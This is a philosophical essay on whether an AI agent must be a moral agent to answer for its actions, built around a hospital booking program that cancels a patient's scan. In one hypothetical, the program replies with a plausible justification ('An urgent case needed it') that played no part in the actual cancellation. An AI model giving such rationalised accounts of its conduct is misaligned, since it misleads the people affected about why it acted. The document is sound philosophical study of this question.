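# Whether Machines Must Be Moral Agents to Answer for What They Do

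## The question and the terms it uses

In moral philosophy, a person is answerable for an action when others can properly ask her for her reasons. Adults routinely ask this of each other, mostly about small things, and it is part of how they hold each other responsible. There is a newer dispute about whether anyone can sensibly ask the same of a machine. It concerns software that acts without step-by-step instructions and can reply in ordinary sentences when asked why it did something.

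In an invented case, a receptionist cancels a hospital patient's Thursday scan on Tuesday, and the patient phones to ask, "Why did you do that?" In a second version, the receptionist's job is done by a booking agent, a program that manages the clinic's calendar and exchanges text messages with patients. No member of staff told it to cancel the appointment, and the patient texts it the same question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, a "Secretary Agent" that schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests. It handles dozens of items an hour, far too many for its owner to check one at a time. "Agent" in these phrases is the engineers' word for a program that pursues goals by taking actions, and does not imply that the program is a moral agent.

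### What the patient might hear back

Suppose the receptionist says that two patients were booked for the same slot. She is giving the patient a causal explanation of the cancellation, without claiming that she acted well or badly. She also doesn't say why this patient lost the slot and the other one kept it.

"An urgent case needed it" is a justification, because she claims that cancelling was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. "Your file said you had asked to cancel" is an excuse, because she admits that the cancellation was a mistake but claims that she was not to blame for it, or less to blame than it seems. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) drew this distinction. With a justification, he wrote, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad"; with an excuse, we admit that it was bad but accept less than full responsibility, or none. In his example, someone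 who drops a tea-tray because an emotional storm was about to break out is offering a justification, while someone who drops it because of a wasp is offering an excuse.

In *The Mark of Responsibility* (2003), the legal philosopher John Gardner set out what a person claims when she offers each defence. Someone who justifies an act claims that other considerations did not defeat all the reasons in its favour, and that she acted on some of those undefeated reasons. The receptionist's justification therefore fails if the urgent case could have gone elsewhere, or if it did need the slot but she only heard about it after she had cancelled. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that she lacked adequate reasons for the act, but claims that she had adequate reasons for the belief, desire or emotion that led her to it. Gardner imagines a man who wanders onto the set of an action film, takes the fight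 for a real one and injures an actor in what he thinks is self-defence. The man has an excuse because his fear was reasonable, although his blow was not. The receptionist likewise has an excuse if the file gave her good grounds to think that the patient had cancelled, but not if the same page included a note to check.

Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both defences exculpate, but that it has proved hard to agree on how they do so differently. One disagreement matters a good deal for machines. Austin's formula makes an excuse sound like a retreat from responsibility, whereas Gardner holds that offering an excuse asserts responsibility in a basic sense, because only someone who can explain herself through reasons has an excuse to offer. He contrasts excuses with explanations that don't appeal to reasons at all, and illustrates the contrast with English murder trials, in the early 1990s,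 of women who had killed abusive partners. Some of them could more easily have pleaded diminished responsibility, on psychiatric evidence. Their supporters pressed instead for the defence of provocation, which allowed a defendant to argue that her anger had been reasonable and did not reduce the killing to a symptom.

If the booking agent sends "Your file said you had asked to cancel" to the patient's phone, the message may be an excuse, or it may be a fault report, like a notice that a thermostat had a broken sensor. The wording is the same either way, so which it is depends on what sort of thing the booking agent is.

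The two remaining replies are admission and apology. In an admission, such as "I shouldn't have cancelled it", the receptionist claims that the act was wrong and that it was hers, and offers no defence. Marks, in *Apt Apologies*, describes an apology in the ordinary contrite sense as combining an acknowledgment of guilt with an expression of regret. People who ask "why?" often want an admission or an apology more than an explanation. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) has one friend ask another why he always chews with his mouth open. "Because I need to breathe while eating" is accurate but misses the point of the question, so "Sorry, I have a cold" is a better reply.

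A program that writes fluent text can produce all five replies, so we can conclude very little from seeing the right sentence on the screen.

### Agents, patients and kinds of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can grasp moral reasons, act on them, and bear responsibility for doing so or failing to. The receptionist is one, as normal adults are. Young children and animals generally are not, though they also cause things to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* therefore separates causal from moral responsibility. A man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but it may be wrong to blame him if he had no reason to expect it. The booking agent caused the cancellation, but whether it could ever be morally responsible is a separate question.

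A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally. In these exchanges, it is the affected party who asks for an explanation. The woman who lost her scan is a patient in both the moral and the medical sense. Tigard takes the term from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who uses it to make the point that responsibility involves two parties. Knowing who knowingly did what does not tell us to whom that person owes an explanation.

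Responsibility also comes in more than one form. Attributability is the relation between a person and conduct that expresses her character or commitments. If the receptionist tends to cancel on people whose accents she dislikes, the cancellation shows something about her, whether or not anyone responds to it. Answerability concerns her judgment. On David Shoemaker's account, which Tigard adopts, she is answerable if she could in principle cite her reasons for cancelling this appointment instead of, say, the one at ten o'clock. Accountability means that other people may properly blame her, impose a sanction or demand that she put things right. It brings with it what P. F. Strawson, in a 1962 lecture, called the reactive attitudes, which include resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt. These are responses to how people treat one another, and they change with what we learn about the other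 person's attitude. A patient who learns that her appointment was cancelled by accident will feel differently than if she learns it was cancelled out of contempt.

A person can be answerable for an act without being accountable for it. Suppose a trainee on her first morning cancels the scan because a written rule requires it. The patient may properly ask her why, and she can explain, but blaming her would be harsh. Philosophers draw these distinctions differently. Some hold that an act's being attributable to a person is enough to hold her accountable for it, and several writers use "answerability" for a broader view of this kind. Shoemaker's narrower sense, in which one can want reasons from a thing without wanting to punish it, seems to require the least of a machine, so the debate about machines has mostly borrowed it.

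### Reasons and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three uses of the word "reason". A normative reason counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acted. An explanatory reason explains why the act happened, and it need not have favoured the act or figured in the person's thinking. For example, reducing child obesity is a normative reason for a government to tax sugary drinks, but it is not the motivating reason if the government's members vote for the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Motivating and explanatory reasons can also differ. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, which never happened, so the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful.

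One cancellation by the receptionist can involve all three kinds of reason. Suppose an urgent case did come in on Tuesday morning, but nobody had told her. She cancelled the scan because the patient had been rude to her a month before, and she acted on the grudge because she had slept for only four hours. The urgent case favours the cancellation, the rudeness motivated it, and the lack of sleep helps to explain it, though she never treated her tiredness as a point in favour of cancelling. If she now tells the patient about the urgent case, what she says about it will be true, but she will mislead the patient about why she cancelled.

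Two of the three are easy to find in the booking agent's case. An urgent case can favour the cancellation just as strongly when a program carries it out. The causes could include a database entry, a scoring rule, or whatever the program learned from earlier bookings. It is doubtful, though, whether the program has a motivating reason. Tigard grants that AI systems cannot give reasons in the sense in which humans have them, but Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons. If they are right, the patient's question has the same kind of answer in both versions of the case. Otherwise, the booking agent can truthfully give only the causes and perhaps a consideration that happens to favour the result.

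### The responsibility gap

Technology ethics came to these distinctions through a worry about blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) started from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she controls, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle well enough, because the operating manual describes what the device will do and an operator who uses it accordingly takes on responsibility for the results. A man who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

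Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias describes an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and somebody loses a great deal of money. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator had changed its own parameters in use and that no one could have predicted what it would do. Nobody had enough control to be justly blamed. Matthias called this growing class of cases the responsibility gap. He accepted that some harms already had no culprit. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society absorbs the loss. But he worried that harms like this would multiply, because he saw no realistic prospect of society giving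 up machines that learn.

A gap of this kind could easily arise in the hospital case. The booking agent has learned from months of appointments that cancelling certain scans two days ahead leaves fewer slots empty, a rule that no one wrote. The company that sold the program blames the hospital's data, and the hospital blames the program.

Many writers doubt that the humans escape blame so easily, and Tigard himself thinks there are often good reasons to hold them responsible. But even a complete solution to the gap would not answer the patient's question. The hospital could apologise and pay compensation without anyone there being able to tell her why she lost her appointment, and she could get an accurate explanation and be no closer to knowing whom to blame. Matthias's opening definition covers both concerns. He wrote that to judge a person responsible is to mean either that she should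 be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fit target for reactions such as resentment and praise. His argument then turned to control. In 2004 there was little point in dwelling on the first half of the definition, because an elevator could not answer questions.

### What would make the exchange worth having

The patient can ask the booking agent a question and get a sentence back. The question is whether the booking agent must be a moral agent for that exchange to be worth having. Tigard does not find it necessary that machines be moral agents, or that human-like reasons motivate their behaviour, "in order for us to have meaningful interactions with them". His claim depends heavily on the word "meaningful", which covers several things in his paper that are worth distinguishing: coming to understand why something happened, getting a reply that satisfies,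 and taking part in the kind of moral exchange that people have with each other.

An exchange may be meaningful in the sense that it is informative, so that the patient learns something true about why she lost her appointment. This requires an accurate reply, but not obviously a moral agent, since a well-kept log could provide the same information. But if she wants to know which consideration the booking agent acted on, and there was none, no reply can inform her of it.

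The reply may instead be useful in practice. For example, she may get a new slot on Friday, or find out that her file contains an error and have it corrected. A reply that is useful is often informative too, but it can be one without the other. "I have booked you in for Friday at nine" solves her problem without explaining anything, while "your slot's priority score fell below the threshold" may be true but no help to her. Her satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a reply was useful or informative, since a smooth but false one can also satisfy her.

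An answer may also be morally significant. When the receptionist says "I should have rung you first, and I'm sorry", she recognises that she owed the patient something and takes a position on her own failure to provide it. The patient can accept or refuse the apology, and either response changes their relations a little. The demand for a moral agent has the most force in this sense of answering. Someone could consistently hold that the booking agent's replies are informative, useful on most days, and never morally significant, so a plain yes or no to the question would be hard to interpret.

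There are four main views. The strictest is that only a moral agent can answer, because it makes sense to demand reasons only from something that can understand the demand as a moral one. Tigard holds that a machine can answer in a weaker sense, which he calls technological answerability, if it can recognise human demands for answers and respond accordingly. A third view is that people must answer for what machines do. In Baum and colleagues' version, the person who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, whether or not she was at fault. The fourth is that machines could themselves become moral agents, in which case a successor to the booking agent might one day owe the patient an answer itself.

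## What it takes for a person to answer for what they did

A patient who calls the clinic to ask why the receptionist cancelled her scan assumes that the receptionist had a reason and can say what it was, and that the answer will affect how she ought to feel about losing her slot. Philosophers disagree about which of these assumptions matters most, but Kiener (2023) offers a starting point that most of them could accept. He describes a theory of answerability as an account of when it is fitting, or even obligatory, for people to explain, justify or excuse their conduct to others. Such a theory bases this on a connection between the conduct and their moral agency, not on the good effects of explaining. A hospital might find that patients complain less when staff explain every cancellation, which would be a sensible reason to adopt the policy, but the patient has a claim to the receptionist's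 explanation whether or not it reduces complaints.

### Resentment and the pleas that soften it

Much of the modern discussion starts from Strawson's (1962) lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*. Determinism is, roughly, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Strawson hoped to reconcile people who thought determinism would undermine blame with people who thought it would not. The latter defended blame as a useful way of regulating behaviour, and their opponents replied that usefulness does not show that anyone deserves blame. Strawson thought both sides had lost sight of how people react to each other when they are personally involved.

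Strawson wanted to remind us how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. A patient, for example, resents having an appointment cancelled out of contempt, but not by accident. Resentment rests on a demand that other people show us some degree of goodwill or regard. We make the same demand on behalf of third parties, and feel indignant when someone disregards it. We also recognise it as a demand on ourselves, which is why we feel obligation and guilt. Strawson doubted that anyone could fully develop some of these attitudes without the rest. Someone who resented every slight to himself and felt guilty about slighting others, but was never indignant on anyone else's behalf, would be a "moral solipsist".

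Some of the pleas that soften resentment are about the injury. Examples are "she didn't know", "she was pushed" and "it was the only way". A person who offers one of these accepts that the receptionist owed the patient goodwill, and claims that she showed it despite appearances. Austin would have sorted these pleas into excuses and justifications, but Strawson groups them together because they have the same effect on the relationship. If the patient accepts "Your file said you had asked to cancel", she stops resenting the cancellation but still sees the receptionist as someone who could have wronged her.

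Other pleas are about the person. We might say that the receptionist wasn't herself because she had been under great strain or was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion. Saying that someone is only a child, or that his mind is thoroughly deranged, goes further. Philosophers now usually call these pleas exemptions. Anyone who accepts one drops the ordinary demand for goodwill, at least in part, and moves towards what Strawson called the objective attitude.

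When we take this attitude to someone, we see him as an object of policy or treatment, a person to manage, train, cure or perhaps just avoid. The attitude leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson says we may still talk and even negotiate with a person we see this way, but we can "at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him". The patient, for example, could bargain with the receptionist for a Friday slot even if she thought the receptionist could not be reasoned with. On Strawson's view, then, a fluent conversation is not enough for one person to answer to another, even if it ends in an agreement.

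We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity, to help set policy, or to escape the strain of dealing with them. A supervisor does this if she stops discussing the receptionist's mistakes with her and quietly routes difficult calls to somebody else. But Strawson thought nobody could keep this attitude up for long, or take it towards everyone.

Strawson also argued that we adopt the objective attitude towards people such as the deranged and children because we find them incapable, in some respect, of ordinary relationships, and never because we have discovered that their behaviour had causes. If determinism is true, everyone's behaviour has causes, and it does not follow that everyone is deranged or a child. Readers often take Strawson to be saying only that we are psychologically unable to give up resentment, a reading that Pamela Hieronymi rejects in *Freedom,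 Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*. Either way, the point about causes applies to machines too. A reason to exempt the booking agent would have to be some capacity that it lacks, and not merely the fact that its programming caused what it did.

### Giving one's own reasons

Strawson wrote about goodwill and said little about the question "why?", which is central to the account Smith (2012) defends in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. She holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to demands to justify it. Such a demand makes sense only if the thing reflects the person's evaluative judgments, meaning their own assessment of what counts as a reason for what. We can ask a man why he is so short, but he can only tell us the causes, because his height doesn't depend on anything he takes to be a reason.

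The test covers more than deliberate actions. A person's beliefs and fears, and what she notices or overlooks, usually reflect her assessment of reasons too, even if she has never put that assessment into words. Suppose the receptionist meant to call the patient about the cancellation but forgot. She didn't choose to forget, but people tend to remember what they think is important, so the patient can reasonably ask her about it.

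A person can be answerable without being at fault. The receptionist is as answerable for a cancellation that saved another patient's life as she is for a spiteful one, and whether she deserves criticism depends on whether she violated a moral norm. Smith says "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to make the demand. A stranger in the waiting room might not be entitled to ask. In a 2015 paper, which Kropf (2026) takes as a starting point in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Smith uses the milder phrase "requests for justification", but she still holds that people are answerable for their conduct because it reflects their assessment of reasons.

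Elliott notes in *Answerable Agency* that this view departs from the traditional requirement of voluntary control, an obvious source of objections. Nobody chooses to forget a phone call, but people don't choose most of their beliefs either, and we routinely ask them to defend those. Voluntary control therefore seems a poor guide to what we can ask people about.

Hieronymi explains the link between conduct and reasons through the idea of settling a question. If the receptionist believes that the file is correct, she has settled for herself whether it is correct. If she intends to cancel the scan, she has settled whether to cancel it. Other people can then ask why she settled the question that way, and she can answer them only with reasons that bear on that question. If she says that she trusts the file because doubting it would make her anxious, she has explained why the belief is comfortable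 but has given no reason to think it true. In a passage Kropf quotes, Hieronymi writes that the things we are answerable for reveal our "answers to certain questions", and so can reveal our minds.

This is why a colleague can't answer in the receptionist's place. The colleague may know exactly why the receptionist cancelled, but the receptionist was the one who decided whether to do it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, similarly contrasts an answerable person with an eyewitness, who gives a detached report of what happened. An answerable person has to explain what good she saw in what she did.

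Some philosophers doubt that answerability is mainly about reasons. O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "why?" applies. O'Brien argues that when we treat people as answerable, we are concerned more with practical standards than with reasons. On her view, we are answerable partly because we carry out complex actions, and our capacity to do so opens us to criticism. A patient who asks a receptionist "How could you cancel it without checking?" seems to have something like this in mind, since she may object only to how the receptionist went about it and not to the receptionist's reasons.

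### One kind of responsibility or three

David Shoemaker thinks Smith has described one kind of responsibility and mistaken it for the whole. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that a complete theory needs all three conceptions in the title. Smith reused that title for her reply. In his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, he matches each conception to a different family of emotions. According to a review in Metapsychology, admiration and disdain go with attributability, pride and regret with answerability, and gratitude and anger with accountability, which depends on a person's regard for others.

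On this account, a person must do more than act on a reason to be answerable. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she must be able to judge among a "contrast class" of reasons, so that her judgment could have been better or worse. The "instead of" test checks for this ability. If the receptionist says only that an urgent case needed a slot, she has given a reason to free a slot but not to free this one in particular. She passes the test if she can add that the patient at ten o'clock had already waited six weeks, while this scan was routine. A receptionist who could see only one consideration at a time would still act on reasons, but she couldn't weigh them against each other.

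Kiener also reports that, in Shoemaker's view, a harmful act reflects a person's judgment if she later stands by her reason for it, or if it makes sense for her to review how she decided and change it. By that standard, a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck is not answerable for the death, though Kiener thinks he is.

Smith rejects both of Shoemaker's distinctions, including the one between attributability and answerability. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He argues that her love is attributable to her because it expresses something deep about her, but that she isn't answerable for it because she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith suspects that the love does rest on reasons, such as a shared history, because a mother who gave the boy up at birth would presumably not feel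 it. She admits that examples won't settle this. Her stronger argument is that Shoemaker's definition of attributability is too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal about how a person behaves towards others. Yet if we call Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, and then learn that he has a severe case of the disorder, we take the word back. Smith thinks we do so because we no longer regard him as answerable for staying away.

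The dispute over accountability matters more for machines. Shoemaker imagines a married couple, George and Martha. Every anniversary George gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, despite her hints, and she is quietly disappointed in him. In another version, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says that Martha holds George answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs, because the affairs violate the demands that define their relationship. Smith replies that George is answerable for both, and that the affairs are simply much worse. She then changes the anniversary story so that Martha loses patience and tells him, with evident resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. George has done nothing different, so if he is now accountable rather than merely answerable, Martha's reaction has changed the kind of responsibility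 he bears, which is hard to believe.

Smith seems to have the better argument in this exchange, but it doesn't show that a person can never have one kind of responsibility without the other. George has all the capacities that either kind could require, so his case is a poor test. Shoemaker needs an example of someone who can judge among reasons but lacks whatever else accountability requires.

If there could be such a person, there could perhaps also be a machine that was answerable without being a fit target for blame. Tigard's proposal depends on this possibility, since he sets accountability aside and asks only whether a machine can give answers. On Smith's view there could be no such machine, because whatever can truly answer for breaking an obligation is also open to reproach for breaking it. Anyone who finds it absurd to resent the booking agent should then conclude that it was never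 answerable. Shoemaker's distinction supports machine answerability less than it may seem to, because judging among competing reasons already takes some normative competence, the ability to recognise and weigh what counts for and against an act.

Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the competence requirements in Shoemaker's book are less well justified than Shoemaker supposes. If so, the three kinds of responsibility may not be as distinct as Shoemaker hopes. Whether there is one type of moral responsibility or many is still an open question, and *It's (almost) all about desert*, a reply to a later article by Shoemaker, lists it among the main disagreements in the field.

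### Answering as a conversation

Smith and Shoemaker mostly ask what must be true of a person before anyone asks her a question. Michael McKenna looks at the whole exchange in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), where he compares holding someone responsible to a conversation with three stages, which he calls moral contribution, moral address and moral account.

The receptionist makes her moral contribution when she cancels the scan. The act has meaning because it shows how much regard she had for the patient, as a remark shows what a speaker thinks. She need not have wanted to tell the patient anything, and may have hoped nobody would notice. Cancelling out of spite is a different contribution from cancelling for an emergency, although the calendar looks the same afterwards.

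The patient's phone call is the moral address. When she asks "Why did you do that?" in an aggrieved voice, she is also protesting. She has taken the cancellation as a sign of disregard and is giving the receptionist a chance to say whether that is right.

The receptionist then gives her moral account. She can correct the patient's interpretation with an excuse or a justification, or accept it and apologise. She can also make things worse, for example by remarking that patients cancel on the clinic all the time. Her answer affects whether the patient can reasonably forgive her, press the point or ask for the manager.

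These stages depend on each other. McKenna holds that the receptionist can make a moral contribution only because she understands the sort of response it might draw and could take part in what follows. A toddler who unplugged the clinic's computer might also make the patient miss her scan, but he would not have expressed disregard for her in McKenna's sense.

Much blame never leads to a conversation. The patient might fume in silence, and people blame the dead. McKenna treats openly expressed blame as the central case and explains private blame in terms of it. In *Defending conversation and responsibility* (2014), he defended the book's central arguments against criticism from Dana Nelkin and Holly Smith.

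Tigard uses the model for a different purpose. He thinks that demanding, giving and receiving answers is valuable in itself, and calls this process a paradigm of what McKenna terms a moral responsibility exchange. But in McKenna's exchange, each party understands what the other is doing. Anyone who claims the same value for a conversation with the booking agent would have to show that the program can take the receptionist's place in the exchange, or that the exchange is still valuable in itself if the program can't.

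### People who can answer only in part

Adults ask children for reasons before the children can give good ones. A mother asks her four-year-old why he hit his sister, knowing that she will get a poor answer. Strawson describes the upbringing of young children as a constantly shifting compromise between the objective attitude and full human involvement, in which "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". The boy isn't yet answerable in the way that his mother is, but he gradually becomes so, partly because she treats him as if he were. The practice makes sense because children are "potentially and increasingly capable" of the attitudes that adults are rehearsing with them. Asking for reasons would be a different activity if children could never develop those attitudes.

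It is harder to say whether psychopaths can answer for what they do. A psychopath is typically an adult who reasons and speaks well enough but has little empathy or guilt. Suppose a psychopathic receptionist cancels the scan because an acquaintance has offered her concert tickets in exchange for the slot. She can explain exactly why she picked this patient instead of the one at ten o'clock, and if her supervisor finds out, she can resolve to be more careful. But she may be unable to see that she owes the patient's interests any consideration.

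Shoemaker used the psychopath as the test case for his theory in 2011. She seems to be the example he needs, since she can judge among at least some kinds of reasons but cannot offer the regard for others that accountability requires. Strawson, who mentions people "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", would expect us to move towards the objective attitude. T. M. Scanlon, whose work inspired Smith's account, has argued instead that such a person remains open to blame because she acts on the judgment that other people's interests do not count. Meyer (2016) takes a middle position, defining all three kinds of responsibility through answerability but allowing that a psychopath can be responsible in one way and not in another. The case can't decide the matter alone, because there is also disagreement about how well psychopaths understand moral reasons.

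The other cases in Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* include clinical depression, dementia, autism, intellectual disability and scrupulosity (an obsessive concern with doing right). We tend to feel ambivalent about how far people with these conditions are responsible for what they do. Shoemaker takes this as evidence that they are responsible in some ways but not others. The alternative reading, that we are simply uncertain about a yes-or-no matter, is difficult to maintain for children, whose abilities visibly grow.

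Ordinary adults fall short too. In *How Can We Answer for Answerability?*, Tierney cites research in which asking people for their reasons did not change their beliefs, and objections made some people hold theirs more strongly. She asks how anyone then succeeds in holding another person answerable. The research concerned political beliefs, which differ considerably from a receptionist's account of what she did to the patient on the phone, and later researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding about objections. People also sometimes invent reasons for their actions and sincerely believe them. A standard of answering that most adults fail would be a poor standard for machines.

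### Five requirements for answering

The receptionist would have to do five things to answer the patient fully, and the theorists insist on different ones.

1. She recognises the question as a claim on her, and not just as something to which she should produce a reply. Strawson needs this because the demand for goodwill applies only to members of the moral community. McKenna needs it because someone who could not understand moral address could not make a moral contribution. Smith asks only that it be reasonable to expect her to defend her reasons, which may come to nearly the same thing.

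2. She judges reasons. Smith and Hieronymi both require that the cancellation reflect her own judgment, whether or not she thought it through. Shoemaker also requires her to be able to compare reasons, so that she can say why she cancelled this scan instead of another. O'Brien gives reasons a smaller role and looks to how well she carries out what she is doing.

3. Her account is sincere. Kropf insists on this, and gives the example of a nurse who expresses regret that a patient came to harm while privately feeling glad. Smith's account makes sincerity part of answering well, but not a condition of being answerable. A receptionist who lies about the cancellation is still answerable for it, and for the lie as well.

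4. She can revise her judgment and repair what she has done. Shoemaker's test looks for revision, because an answerable person can go back over a bad decision and change how she decides. Strawson comes closer to repair when he says that to ask for forgiveness is partly to repudiate the attitude one showed. Kiener says that answering may also involve apologising and assuring the people affected that one shares their values.

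5. She has something at stake. For Strawson, people who make moral demands of others also feel guilt when they fail to meet them, and can accept a punishment as their due. Shoemaker requires something of the kind for accountability, because a sanction has to matter to the person who receives it, but his test for answerability does not mention it. Smith doesn't make it a separate condition. The receptionist could lose her job over the cancellation, or the patient's trust, or some of her own self-respect.

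## The view that only a moral agent can answer

A booking agent can write "I understand that you have a right to know why" as easily as "Friday at nine". People who hold the strict view think that the agent doesn't understand anything or acknowledge any right when it writes the first sentence, so the patient hasn't had an answer, however well the sentence reads. They can argue for this from what it is to make a demand, what it takes to act for a reason, or what machines are and how they come to exist. Any one of these arguments could fail without the others failing.

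### Making a demand

If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she could point out that there would be less pain in the world if he moved. That would be an equally good reason for a bystander to pull him off. She could also demand that he move, because it is her foot. This gives him a reason that depends on her authority to make the demand. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that ideas such as obligation, rights and moral responsibility all involve reasons of this kind.

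In an interview, *Morality from the second-person standpoint* (2006), Darwall explains that anyone who addresses a claim to another person as legitimate presupposes that she has the standing to make it and that it gives him a distinctive reason to comply. He includes requests and reproaches as well as demands, so it doesn't help much to say that the patient is only asking politely. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall adds that the other person is answerable to the speaker in some way and owes her claim at least some consideration, even if he doesn't comply.

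The woman could also get her foot back by frightening the man. A demand differs from a threat because it assumes that he can see that it is legitimate and could make the same demand of himself. According to the review of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he ties moral obligation to standing demands from the whole moral community, based on principles that free and rational agents could accept. His account yields an argument about machines:

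1. To ask someone to answer for an act is to address a claim to her.
2. This presupposes that she can recognise the speaker's authority and hold herself to the claim.
3. Only a moral agent can do both.
4. Therefore, it makes sense to ask only a moral agent to answer.

The booking agent does check a kind of authority. Before it discusses an appointment, it might ask for the patient's date of birth and refuse to continue if the date is wrong. But this check only determines whom it may give information to. The patient claims that the clinic owed her some consideration before it took her slot away, and a program can run the identity check perfectly without registering any such obligation.

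A more ambitious program might also respond to reproaches. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats this as a goal for engineers, at least for military robots, because robots will sometimes make mistakes and need to respond appropriately when people blame them. This is a good reason to build machines that change their behaviour when people complain, but it doesn't show that such machines would meet Darwall's condition, since threats change behaviour too.

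Small children pose a problem for the second premise. A father tells his two-year-old son to say sorry to his sister, knowing that the boy has no idea what authority anyone has over him. The father plainly isn't confused, but he would be if a demand made sense only when the other party could already recognise it as legitimate.

One reply is that the father treats the boy as if he already had an ability in order to help him acquire it. Philosophers call this treating him proleptically. It is reasonable because children normally acquire the ability, and because such conversations help them do so. It also matters that the boy who hears the demand now is the same boy who will later understand it.

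This practice is hard to extend to the booking agent. The patient's text message may have no effect on the program once the conversation closes. If the company that sells the program uses complaints to train a new version, that somewhat resembles bringing up a child. But the company is probably training for fewer complaints, and a program could achieve that by becoming more soothing. Someone could build a machine that kept learning from the people who reproached it, with the aim of making it a moral agent. People would then have some reason to address demands to it before it became one, provided they also had reason to think the method could work.

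The example of the child also threatens the strict view less than it first appears to. The two-year-old's "sorry" is not yet an apology. His father's demand was worth making, but it doesn't follow that the boy has answered it. The argument from address therefore seems to succeed against an ordinary booking agent, though it leaves open whether some other machine could have the abilities Darwall requires.

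### Acting for a reason

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to machines. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, the oversleeping explains their absence, but it isn't a consideration they acted on. If they go to a doctor because they keep oversleeping, they are acting on that consideration, so it is a motivating reason. Robots clearly have explanatory reasons, which Sandis divides into structuring causes, such as how someone programmed the robot, and triggering causes in its environment. It is less clear whether robots have motivating reasons.

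When the booking agent cancels the scan, the structuring cause is its learned rule about cancelling two days ahead, and the triggering cause is the arrival of Tuesday. Suppose an urgent case also happens to come in that morning. When the patient asks why she lost her slot, the program finds the urgent case in the calendar and texts her, "An urgent case needed it." The urgent case would have been a good reason to cancel, but it had nothing to do with the cancellation. On the strict view, every justification from a machine has a similar defect:

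1. A justification reports a consideration on which the speaker acted, and claims that it was good enough.
2. Only something that acts in the light of considerations has one to report.
3. The booking agent does not act in the light of considerations, because its behaviour has only causes.
4. Therefore, its justifications report nothing.

If Gardner is right that an excuse also appeals to the speaker's reasons, the booking agent's excuses fail too.

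Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) offers some support for it. Philosophers commonly explain actions by the agent's beliefs and desires, and AI agents are not known to have mental states in this traditional sense. But the premise needs the stronger claim that AI agents lack such states.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser went further in a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons. Their first objection, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) describes it, is that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could reduce moral judgment to an exhaustive list of principles, and nobody can. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that any code of conduct, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. The same post replies that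 programmers needn't write such a list, because a machine could infer its own principles from many sample cases. That reply is stronger now than in 2015, because language models can discuss moral cases at length without anyone having written them a complete moral code.

The second objection would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. Purves and his co-authors accept that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a soldier. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that does so only 5% of the time but cannot use moral reasons to guide its choices. Insisting on the soldier seems odd, but Purves and his co-authors reply that anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't.

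*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) quotes a passage that illustrates this with a sociopathic soldier. The soldier takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see harm to others as a reason against doing something. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers while keeping to the rules that protect civilians and limit the use of force. The argument is that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should also be uneasy about sending the machine. On this view, that is a serious reason against using such weapons, but other considerations could outweigh it.

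Dombrovszki objects that the argument would count equally against driverless cars, which may also have to make life-and-death decisions. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that it is unsound even for weapons. Neither criticism is a problem for someone who only wants to show that machines can't answer for what they do, because she can apply the argument to cars too and makes no claim about which machines armies may use.

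The sociopath is a bigger problem for her, because he does act for reasons. If someone asks him why he fired, he can say that his commander ordered it and that the target was an enemy combatant. Both statements may be true, and he may have acted on both. But he can't truthfully say he held his fire elsewhere out of concern for the people living there. If the booking agent is like him, it has motivating reasons and lacks only moral ones, so the third premise is false.

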